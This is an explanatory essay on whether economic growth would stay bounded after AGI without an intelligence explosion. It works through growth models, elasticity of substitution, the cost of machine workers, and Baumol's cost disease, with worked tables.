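# Economic growth after AGI: whether it would stay bounded without an intelligence explosion

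## What would it mean for growth to stay bounded after AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task a person can do. Some executives at the companies trying to build it expect the economy to grow by 10 to 15 per cent a year or more, while many economists who study growth expect a few per cent a year even with very capable AI. Both groups expect a change from the current US growth rate of about 2 per cent.

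Experts disagree mainly over what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less over how fast AI will progress, according to a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), for example, the economists Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun, but they answer the title's question with "probably not".

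### Human-level workers and superhuman minds

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that matter for growth forecasts. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, defines AGI as the ability to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, requires only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An AGI that met only these definitions could design a house, but someone else would have to lay the bricks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, also considers physical tasks, which would be done by robots that AI controls. Forecasting growth with such robots requires a much stronger assumption about technology than forecasting it without them.

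Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is a loop in which AI improves AI, quickly raising its capability far past the human level. AGI need not bring either, though people often talk as if it would.

Suppose a company builds an AI exactly as good as an ordinary engineer. The company can copy the AI perfectly, including whatever the AI has learned on the job, so with enough hardware it can run a million copies. Together they can do a million ordinary engineering jobs at once, but they may still fail at a problem that no living engineer can solve.

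Genewein and colleagues would not draw this line so sharply. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each sped up by orders of magnitude with more computing power, would amount to superintelligence as a group. They count a system as superintelligent if, roughly, it outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and a large enough group of copies might do that. This seems right for work that divides easily into parts. Whether it holds for other work depends on how much near-identical systems gain from collaborating, which Genewein and colleagues list as an open question. They are also unsure about the self-improvement loop. Automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips, and self-improvement might stall.

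An intelligence explosion is also different from an explosion in output, so ruling out the first does not settle whether growth would stay bounded. Moll and Imas expect something like an intelligence explosion without an explosion in output. Trammell and Korinek describe the opposite case, in which machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines, and growth rises dramatically even if no machine does research.

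### Four meanings of "bounded"

Growth, in this debate, means growth in real gross domestic product (GDP): the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year, after stripping out changes in prices. It is an imperfect gauge of technology. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technological development could in principle accelerate enormously while real GDP growth hardly moved. A low number after AGI would therefore not prove that little had happened. Still, GDP is what nearly everyone is forecasting, and a claim that its growth will stay "bounded" could mean any of these:

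1. Growth stays near 2 per cent a year. AI might still make people richer through a level effect, which is a one-time rise in output that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged.
2. Growth rises but stays in single digits.
3. Growth climbs to some high rate, say 20 or 30 per cent a year, and then holds steady.
4. Output never becomes infinite at a finite date.

Some growth models do produce the last of these, infinite output. If an economy takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, the intervals add up to twenty years, so the economy doubles infinitely many times before year twenty. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. In an earlier version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2020) call this a "Type II growth explosion", and they reserve "Type I" for an economy whose growth rate rises forever without output becoming infinite at any date. They add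 that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth, even at a modest rate. An economy could still follow one of these curves for a while, until limits on land or energy slowed it.

So nobody needs to defend finite output against serious opposition. The executives dispute the idea that growth will stay near 2 per cent, and they dispute the single-digit ceiling too. (They are not uniform about it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given the range of 10 to 15 per cent, but in e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*, a Czech newspaper report, he concedes that there is no scientific way to calculate such figures. Elon Musk's guess for next year, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*, is the one in the headline.)

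Moll and Imas also reject the idea that growth will stay at 2 per cent. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline, which they call massive. They argue that growth will stay in single digits, but only for the next 10 to 15 years, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. They have bet money that real US GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. The bet allows for faster growth than the essay does, so growth of 12 per cent would refute the essay without losing them the bet. They also grant that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits.

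Much of the disagreement between executives and economists is about timing. Jones takes the 2 per cent view seriously, but in slides from February 2026 he sums up his simulations as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" That is compatible with what Moll and Imas expect for the 2030s and with what the enthusiasts expect for the next century. Trammell and Korinek give no dates. They argue that if capital can fully replace labour in production, neither the 2 per cent rate nor the single-digit ceiling should hold. Growth would then either settle at a high constant rate or keep accelerating, depending on whether the machines keep improving.

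### What the percentages add up to

Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because they compound. Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how many times richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate that implies. Doubling output in 15 years, which seems like a lot, takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Increasing it tenfold takes 16.6 per cent a year, and after another 15 years at that rate the economy would be a hundred times its starting size.

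| Annual growth | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

People usually call growth explosive once it reaches about ten times today's rate, as in the bottom row. "Double-digit growth" means any rate from 10 per cent upwards, so two people who both predict it may disagree by a factor of a hundred about the size of the economy in 30 years.

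The table also assumes that the new growth rate begins immediately. It won't, so growth would have to be faster later to reach the same output by the same date. If growth stays at 2 per cent for five years and output still has to double by year 15, growth must average about 6.1 per cent over the remaining ten years.

Talk of "doublings" is ambiguous without a time period. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to factor "economic doublings" into their picture of the 2030s. Moll and Imas take him to mean 100 per cent growth a year, which would multiply output roughly a thousandfold within the decade. But his phrase also fits two doublings in ten years, which would only quadruple output and need about 15 per cent growth a year.

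The arithmetic shows that anyone who predicts growth of 16 per cent a year is also predicting a hundredfold rise in 30 years. Such a rise would be strange, but so would a machine that can do any job, so the arithmetic is not evidence against fast growth.

### The 2 per cent line

The main reason for economists' caution is a chart. Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, shows average income per person in the United States over the last 150 years on a scale where constant growth makes a straight line. The data hug a line that rises by 2 per cent a year. The Great Depression pulls them below it and the recovery around the Second World War brings them back, and there is not much else to see. Compounded over 150 years, 2 per cent multiplies income about twentyfold. (At 16.6 per cent a year the same rise would take about 19 years.)

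In 1870 the country barely used electricity. It later gained electric factories, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Economists call many of these general-purpose technologies because they change production in nearly every industry, and some also sped up research by giving scientists better instruments. Yet Jones concludes, in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate.

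Computing is the hardest precedent to reconcile with the expectation that AI will be different. A desktop machine today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Timothy Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, asks what a person in 1970 would have predicted if they had known this in advance. Growth carried on at 2 per cent, which would not have been the obvious guess.

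Jones offers two explanations. The first is that ideas get harder to find. On this view, each great invention runs into diminishing returns, and the economy needs the next one to keep growing at the same rate. AI might then keep growth at 2 per cent for another 50 years, when it would otherwise have slowed. The second is that a few slow tasks hold back the fast ones.

The line describes one country, but the pattern is wider. The economist Nicholas Kaldor noted in 1957 that growth in output per person was roughly constant over the long run, and it has remained so across industrialised countries. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organisation, holds that past general-purpose technologies did set off periods of faster productivity growth. Both can be true, since one decade of faster growth hardly shows on a chart covering fifteen decades.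 A more serious objection to relying on the line is that it starts too late. Trammell and Korinek call constant exponential growth a recent historical anomaly, because the world economy barely grew before the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate has jumped once, from near zero to over 2 per cent, and they see no reason to insist that it cannot jump again.

Jones, who has spent his career studying this chart, expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. He regards another stretch of 2 per cent growth as the worst case. That seems a fair reading. The line is strong evidence that an impressive technology need not raise the growth rate, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that could do all the work, because no technology on the chart came close to doing that.

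### Why piling up machines has not been enough

Economists represent an economy with a production function, Y = F(K, L), which gives the output Y produced by capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L. They usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. A second earth with the same labour and capital would presumably produce as much as the first.

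Output can also grow because people find better ways to use what they have. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital, and its growth is the part of output growth that added inputs do not explain. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) attributes most past TFP growth in the United States to better machines.

If only the machines double, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If the price of machines falls by 1 per cent relative to labour, firms increase their use of machines relative to labour by σ per cent. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, since no number of left shoes makes up for a missing right one. Handmade and factory-made goods have a high σ, because most buyers will accept either.

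σ = 1 is an important dividing line. For example, an economy might produce 100 units of output from 100 units of machines (K) and 100 units of labour (L), with the two inputs weighted equally. If it adds machines while the number of workers stays the same, the standard formula gives output of 2KL/(K + L) when σ = ½ and √(KL) when σ = 1.

| Machines | Labour | Output if σ = ½ | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
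| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 198 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | just under 200 | 10,000 |

With σ at one half, the shortage of workers keeps output below 200, however many machines the economy has. With σ at 1, output has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in machines multiplies it by only about 3.2, so growth from accumulation alone fades towards zero. Adding machines can sustain growth indefinitely only if σ stays above 1 and the economy saves and invests enough.

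Trammell and Korinek, citing the empirical literature, put σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, at no more than 1 today. That fits the long straight line on Jones's chart. Firms can build more machines but not more workers, so lasting growth in income per person has had to come from technology that makes each worker more effective. In the developed world, that technology has improved by about 2 per cent a year. An AGI that handles cognitive and physical tasks would function as a worker, so firms could add workers by buying more machines.

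## How could AGI raise growth without superintelligence?

For most of history, land limited output. Populations grew to whatever size the land could feed, so labour was plentiful and cheap. Once industrialisation let people accumulate machines and factories, labour became the scarce input. Korinek tells this history in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US network of economists. He thinks AI could end the scarcity of labour much as industrialisation loosened the limit set by land.

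*Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, says labour is probably the only key input that can't readily be scaled up as the economy grows. Human populations grow by a few per cent a year at most, and a new worker takes about twenty years to raise. An AGI that could do physical as well as cognitive work would be manufactured instead, and it wouldn't need to be more intelligent than human workers.

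### Diminishing returns when machines can be workers

In the earlier example of an economy with 100 workers, each extra machine added less output than the one before. If that economy had 1,000 machines, and machines that could do a worker's job cost the same as any others, the owners would put 450 to work alongside the 100 people and keep 550 as equipment. With 550 units of labor and 550 of equipment, the economy would produce 550 units of output.

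With 10,000 machines, the economy produces 5,050 units of output if machines can also do human work. If only humans could do that work, it would produce 1,000 units when the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor (σ) is 1, or 198 when σ is ½. When machines can do human work, the elasticity doesn't affect output, because it matters only when the two inputs get out of proportion, and an economy that can build both will keep them in proportion. Investment therefore no longer has diminishing returns, and ten times the machines gives close to ten times the output, even if nobody invents anything.

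If AGI could do only cognitive tasks, physical work would still need people, so returns would diminish, though more slowly than they do now.

In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Clancy and the AI researcher Besiroglu debate whether AI is different from earlier inventions. Besiroglu says it is, because electricity and computers took over parts of the work without replacing the worker, so the supply of workers still grew only as fast as the population. Clancy replies that machines have been taking over work for a century, such as on docks and assembly lines, and growth has stayed steady. He accepts that growth would speed up if machines could do everything, but he doubts that it would during the long period in which they can do most things.

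Besiroglu also points out that double-digit growth has happened before, in China, South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore. Those economies were catching up with richer ones, and Clancy notes that people don't usually credit that growth to a sudden influx of intelligence. Still, their growth shows that ports, power grids and construction can keep up with an economy growing 10 per cent a year, at least when it is copying what already exists elsewhere.

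### A workforce that doubles every year

*Taking AGI Literally*, an April 2026 draft post by Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, gives a numerical example. He assumes AGI can do every task that any human can do, including physical ones, and that each AGI is interchangeable with a human worker. He starts with 100 million AGIs in the United States, roughly one for each high-end AI chip likely to exist in the world in 2030, and has their number double every year. He uses the textbook production function in which labour receives two thirds of income, Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

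If effective labour doubles each year while capital stays fixed, output grows by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59, which is a rise of 59 per cent a year. Cunningham mistakenly puts the rise at one third.

But effective labour would not double at first, because the United States also has about 170 million human workers, whose number barely changes. In the first year the total would rise from 270 million to 370 million, or 37 per cent. Its growth would approach a yearly doubling only once people had become a small part of the workforce.

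| Year | AGIs (millions) | AGIs and people (millions) | Growth in effective labour | Growth in output, capital fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 270 | – | – |
| 1 | 200 | 370 | 37% | 23% |
| 2 | 400 | 570 | 54% | 33% |
| 3 | 800 | 970 | 70% | 43% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,770 | 82% | 49% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,370 | 90% | 54% |

Cunningham's figure of one third happens to be right for the second year. Growth is in double digits from the start, and after five years output is more than five times as high.

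Capital would also grow, as firms built offices, tools and factories for the new workers, and Cunningham expects output to be roughly doubling every year "pretty soon". His model does reach that rate in the long run, but if the economy starts from today's ratio of capital to output and invests a fifth of its output in ordinary capital, growth is still only about 65 per cent in the fifth year.

Cunningham's starting number of 100 million is plausible given the growth in computing power, although software that can do the jobs is still missing. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The stock of those chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, and at that pace it could run 100 million before the end of 2028. Epoch AI, in *Hundreds of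 millions of AI agents are coming* (October 2026), likewise holds that the current buildout of computing power could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

### What it costs to copy a machine

Cunningham assumes that the number of AGIs doubles every year. In a real economy, people would have to pay for them with output they could otherwise have consumed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the price of an Nvidia H100, the kind of chip that Cunningham counts, at around $30,000. At that price, going from 100 million AGIs to 200 million would cost $3 trillion, which is a tenth of US output in 2024 and six times what the country spent on information-processing equipment that year. The following year's doubling would cost $6 trillion. An economy growing as fast as Cunningham's could afford this, particularly if chips got cheaper, but the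 growth of the workforce would still depend on saving and on the price of machines.

In the simplest, extreme case, machines do all the work, technology stands still, and land and other things people cannot build do not run short. Output Y is then proportional to the stock of machines K, so Y = AK, where A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. People invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the machines wears out each year. The stock therefore grows by sAK − δK a year, and the whole economy grows at a rate of sA − δ.

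Suppose people invest 20 per cent of output, a unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, and 5 per cent of capital wears out. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, which is 3 per cent a year. If a unit of capital produces 1 unit of output instead, growth is 15 per cent.

The value of 0.4 is close to the present US ratio of output to capital, since Erdil and Besiroglu put the capital stock at $70 trillion and output in 2024 was about $29 trillion. An economy in which machines did every job could therefore grow at 3 per cent a year, hardly faster than today's. Full automation keeps growth from accumulation from fading, but does not by itself make it fast. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is very low, the stock of machines grows slowly, and so does output. If A keeps rising because the machines improve, the growth rate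 rises too.

Nobody has a good estimate of A, the output per unit of capital. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) uses the same formula and says he has no credible figure for a capital stock that would include robots, data centres, power systems, mines, and the machinery to reproduce all of them. He borrows a growth rate of 18 per cent from a model by Korinek and Suh (2024), which rests on two assumptions. A is 0.5, only a little above the present ratio, and households choose to invest 56 per cent of output. With a more ordinary investment share of 25 per cent and slower depreciation, A would have to be 0.92 to give the same growth.

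| Output per unit of capital (A) | Share invested (s) | Depreciation (δ) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 5% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.92 | 25% | 5% | 18% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15% |

People might well save more if the return on capital were very high, but 56 per cent is a great deal to count on.

Hanson made an early version of this argument in 2001. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds computers that can do human jobs to an ordinary growth model, and growth then depends on the price of those computers. While computers are expensive, they do a few jobs, people do the rest, and output grows at 4.3 per cent a year. Once computers are cheap enough to replace workers generally, growth jumps to a continuous rate of 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months. If people keep some jobs, for example because customers value being served by a human, output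 doubles every 27 months.

Hanson also assumed that the price of computers halves every two years forever. If the price stays constant instead and his other parameters are unchanged, his formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent after the transition, the same as before it. To be conservative, he had assumed that doubling every input would less than double output. Most of the faster growth in his model comes from machine workers becoming ever cheaper to make, and replacing people adds little without that.

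However, machines that can do all work may be expensive when they first appear. Trammell and Korinek show that if such a machine costs a fixed amount, rising wages will eventually make it worth building, but this could take a very long time. If a machine cost $500,000 a year and replaced a worker earning $60,000, and wages rose by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 107 years for the machine to become cheaper than the worker.

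Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which machines build more machines without human help, but people are still needed to produce what consumers buy. If consumption depends on capital with a weight of one third and the stock of machines grows by 15 per cent a year, consumption grows by 5 per cent. They set this case aside because it requires a σ of exactly 1 in consumer goods, but it shows that explosive growth in machines need not bring explosive growth in consumption. They find little evidence in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment that machine-building has become self-reinforcing so far.

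### Three routes to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu, who both worked at Epoch AI, give three reasons why AI that can substitute for human workers might raise world output 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single year.

One way is that the AI workforce could grow fast. One model assumes no technical progress and has the economy buy AI workers and ordinary capital out of its savings. Growth then exceeds 30 per cent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that people invest. A best guess is that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and that much computing on 2023 hardware costs about $15,000 per worker. At that price, a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough, and Western countries have saved that much in the past.

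The same saving rate gave only 3 per cent growth earlier because A, the output per unit of capital, was much lower. For 20 per cent saving to produce 30 per cent growth, even ignoring depreciation, each unit of capital has to produce 1.5 units of output a year, nearly four times the present US ratio. Erdil and Besiroglu reach that ratio because AI workers are so cheap in their model. An American worker, using existing buildings and equipment, produces about $170,000 a year. If an AI replacement costs $15,000, investors will invest heavily in AI workers and comparatively little in buildings, and a dollar of capital will produce far more than it does now.

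The result depends on the $15,000 figure, which is uncertain. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, as some estimates suggest, the cost becomes $150,000 and, under the formula, people would have to save everything they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at the prices of the time. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. Industrial robots for jobs like spot welding cost around $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83 per cent, far more than any country saves.

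Other considerations suggest a lower cost. Erdil and Besiroglu expect robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them. They estimate that the price of computing hardware halves about every two and a half years, which would cut it by a factor of 16 in a decade. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) reports that the price of AI is falling thirteenfold a year. The calculation also counts a machine that runs day and night as one worker, even though it works more hours than a person. So an AGI with only cognitive skills could well be cheap enough, but the model also requires physical labour, and the case that this will be cheap is much weaker.

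Increasing returns to scale are another reason to expect explosive growth. Doubling the number of machines and workers would more than double output, because some of the new workers would do research and any number of people can use their ideas at once. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate in which doubling research effort permanently makes productivity about 25 per cent higher than it would have been. Doubling everything would then multiply output by about 2.5. Reinvesting the extra output would allow a bigger expansion next time, so growth would keep accelerating.

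In this model, growth accelerates only if β + λ/φ exceeds 1. Here β measures how output responds to more machines and workers at a given level of technology (β = 1 means output doubles when both double), and λ/φ measures how productivity responds to research effort. With λ/φ at 0.32, growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68, so the argument holds even if returns to production diminish quite a lot.

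Tom Davidson made a similar argument in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise. In the distant past, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. This feedback loop ended around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because an economy can turn extra output directly into more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this a relatively strong argument, though they allow that institutions may matter more for growth than they do in such models. The argument relies on research, unlike the plain argument from labour.

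Finally, automation could produce a burst of output even if people remain necessary. Suppose machines supply an unlimited amount of nine tenths of all tasks, and people do the remaining tenth. Workers would all move to the remaining tasks, giving each ten times as much labour. That alone would raise output tenfold. The abundance of what machines supply would also partly make up for the scarcity of what people supply, raising output further. If people still do a fraction f of tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ now measures how easily one task substitutes for another. With f at one tenth and σ at one half, output rises a hundredfold.

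That is a level effect, so the growth it causes depends on how quickly it arrives. A hundredfold rise means growth of 58 per cent a year if it takes 10 years, but less than 10 per cent a year if it takes 50. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly regard this as the least robust of their arguments. In 2023 all the computing hardware in the world could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, which is far from unlimited. They also admit they have no good information about f. If people still did a quarter of all tasks, the gain would be sixteenfold.

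### More workers, not better ones

AGI could raise growth by adding workers who are no more intelligent than humans. This argument does not depend on whether more intelligence would be worth very much, which sceptics often doubt. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks humans are already near the limits of intelligence, and the economist Tyler Cowen points out that IQ is only loosely correlated with wages. Cunningham replies that his exercise increases the number of workers without changing their ability. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration, which makes an economy larger whether or not the immigrants are cleverer than the existing population.

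Unlike immigrants, machines that join the workforce may not consume anything. When immigration doubles an economy's output, twice as many people share it, so the average person is no richer. If machines double output, the original population can have twice as much each. Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the objection that machines might not raise living standards this much. An economy can feed and house twice as many people by doing more of what it already does, but giving the same people twice as much may require better things rather than more of them. Human-level workers who make no discoveries might be poor at supplying those.

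Erdil and Besiroglu point to the rich as evidence of what people would buy with more income. In most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without new technology. This argument seems right for bigger houses, private tuition and better medical care, but it works less well for things the rich enjoy because others cannot have them. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that explosive growth would be significantly harder to reach if AI could not speed up research.

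The quality of work can also rise without superintelligence. Human workers vary a lot in skill and conscientiousness, and employers can't fill every job with the best ones. A company that runs AI workers could find the best system for each job and copy only that one. If every electrician were as good as today's best electrician, the average would rise a good deal without any electrician exceeding human level.

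### Ordinary jobs or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will create most of its value by automating ordinary work across the economy. Many leaders of AI companies instead expect AI to matter mainly through science. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, talks about curing all diseases, and Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* focuses on biology and neuroscience. If these leaders are right, growth would depend on making AI good at discovery, and the supply of ordinary labour would matter little.

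Erdil and Barnett begin with growth accounting. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. Official statistics attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private firms, and Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research, so research and development explains some 20 per cent of the growth in labour productivity. About half of the growth came from workers having more capital, and much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

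They then compare what each use of AI could add. The US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 1 per cent increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, which they estimate is five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research. This suggests that AI would create the most value by automating the work the economy spends the most on.

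The 20 per cent figure understates the contribution of research, however, because workers kept getting more capital partly as a result of better technology, which kept investment worthwhile. If all long-run growth traces back to total factor productivity, research accounts for half of it on Erdil and Barnett's numbers (0.4 points out of 0.8). This weakens their conclusion but doesn't overturn it, since half of growth still comes from other sources. They also consider a more generous estimate, which credits research with every gain in total factor productivity. Even then, a given percentage increase in research effort raises output by about half as much as the same increase in labour.

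These figures describe small changes in an economy where researchers are scarce, so they can't establish what a thousandfold increase in research would do, especially if the research is into AI itself. Erdil and Barnett think an explosion from AI research alone is unlikely, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas.

Their other argument is about the order in which jobs will be automated. Of the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that only six could be done by pure reasoning. The rest include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, where there is far more money to be made. The classification is their own judgement, and a few of the choices are debatable, such as putting "plan and direct studies" beyond pure reasoning. But it's hard to see how anyone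 could fully automate laboratory work without a machine that could also work in a warehouse.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, the absence of an intelligence explosion would remove a minor source of growth and leave the main one. Fast growth would also be easy to foresee, because machines would first take over a large share of ordinary work.

### The labour that is already cheap online

Cunningham challenges his own view with an argument he used to press on colleagues at OpenAI. Employers can already hire people over the internet, often in low-wage countries, yet outsourced work is only a small share of the economy. This suggests that output might not explode even if the price of online labour fell to zero.

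He answers that online labour is cheap because of its quality, not because it is online, since plenty of people are paid very well for jobs they do over the internet. This is a fair reply, but it seems at odds with his insistence that only quantity matters. The two claims are consistent if he means the quantity of labour across the full range of human skills. A million extra beginners would do little for a hospital that needs surgeons, but an AGI that can do every task any human can do would supply surgeons too.

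A better answer is that hiring online does not create any workers. When a firm in Chicago hires an accountant in Manila, the accountant moves from one job to another, and the gain is only the difference between what they produce in the new job and what they produced in the old one. AGI would add new workers for as long as investors would pay for hardware. Online hiring is not a test of that, because the number of people alive limits its total supply of workers.

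The online market does show that employers are far from treating a remote stranger as interchangeable with a colleague. Someone has to explain the task, check the result and take the blame for mistakes, even when the stranger works for free. AI may be removing some of this work. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults, reported in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five US workers said that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. The survey shows that people substitute AI for other people for some tasks, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce as a result.

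The objection is strongest against an AGI that can do only cognitive tasks, because online labour is also purely cognitive and does not speed up physical work.

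## Why might a few tasks that only people do hold growth down?

If AI speeds up only part of the work in an economy, the rest can hold total output down, however cheap the faster part becomes. The usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its booster rockets. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. Conversable Economist takes the example from an essay by Jones, who uses it to explain weak links, which are essential tasks whose slow improvement limits total output however good the other tasks become.

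Ordinary businesses have weak links too. Jones points out that to make money from the iPhone, a company has to design, manufacture, market and sell it and look after the customers, and that failing at any one of these can destroy much of the value.

### An economy as a list of tasks

Economists study weak links with a task model. In Jones and Tonetti's version, an economy has many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. A restaurant, for example, has to cook food and wash dishes. A machine can completely replace the person washing dishes, but extra clean dishes cannot make up for missing food. People and machines are therefore substitutes within a task, while the tasks are complements, because each is of little use without the others.

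In symbols, the output of task i is

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that work on the task, and each ψ is the amount that one unit of capital or labour gets done. If all tasks are equally important, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another, rather than how easily machines substitute for workers. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even if the output of every task but one became infinite, total output would be no higher than that last task's output.

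Jones and Tonetti define automation as firms handing a task to machines once machines do it more cheaply than people. The list of tasks stays the same. Farmers first tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but Jones and Tonetti count all three as the same task.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet needed as many musicians, and as many minutes, to play a piece as it had a century before. Factories had meanwhile become far more productive and paid their workers more. Concert halls had to raise pay too or lose their musicians to other jobs, so concerts became expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Spending shifts towards goods and services whose productivity grows slowly, as long as people can't easily do without them.

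The task model produces the same shift. In the earlier example with σ at ½, ten times as many machines raised output by 82 per cent, and a second tenfold increase raised it by only another 9 per cent. Making machines more productive has the same effect as adding more of them. With each tenfold improvement, the machines' task falls as a share of spending, from 50 per cent to 9 and then to 1. After that, the economy can grow hardly any faster than people improve at their task.

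Computers seem to have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that computers and related equipment earned about 3.7 per cent of US private business income before the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and 4.3 per cent during it. The share has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though firms use vastly more computing, because the price of computing has fallen faster than its use has grown.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's cost disease to AI in a 2019 paper. Jones (2025) sums up their view as being that AI is the latest form of automation, a process more than 200 years old, and that the cost disease may limit its effect on growth. The 2019 paper also allowed for explosive growth if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

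In the model, automating more tasks can offset the cost disease. Capital's share of income falls as machines get better at the tasks they already do, and rises as they take over new ones. Benjamin Jones and Liu showed in 2024 that these two effects can cancel out, which would explain how capital's share could stay fairly steady through decades of automation. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), where machines improve by learning from data, the second effect is stronger and capital's share grows, even though the tasks are complements. So whether growth slows depends on whether machines keep taking over the slow tasks, not on the cost disease alone.

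### What infinite productivity would add

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much richer an economy would become if machines got infinitely good at some of its tasks and nothing else changed. As an analogy, suppose a commute takes 60 minutes, 20 of them by train. If the train became instantaneous, the commute would still take 40 minutes, so the commuter would travel 1.5 times as fast overall. The train took one third of the time, and 1/(1 − ⅓) is 1.5. When σ is ½, the same formula applies to the economy, with those tasks' share of total costs in place of the train's share of the time.

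For other values of σ the reasoning is similar. In the formula for total output, every task adds a term to a sum, and with competitive markets each task's share of that sum equals its share of costs. When σ is below 1 the exponent on each term is negative, so a term shrinks as the task's output grows, and it vanishes when the output becomes infinite. If the tasks in question had a cost share of s, the sum falls to 1 − s of its old value. Converting the sum back into output gives the result:

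new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is ½. Jones and Tonetti also consider a much larger change, in which AI becomes infinitely good at all cognitive work. They assume that labour receives two thirds of income and that half of this pays for cognitive work, so its share of income, s, is one third.

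| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Share of costs | Output multiplies by, if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all tasks | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

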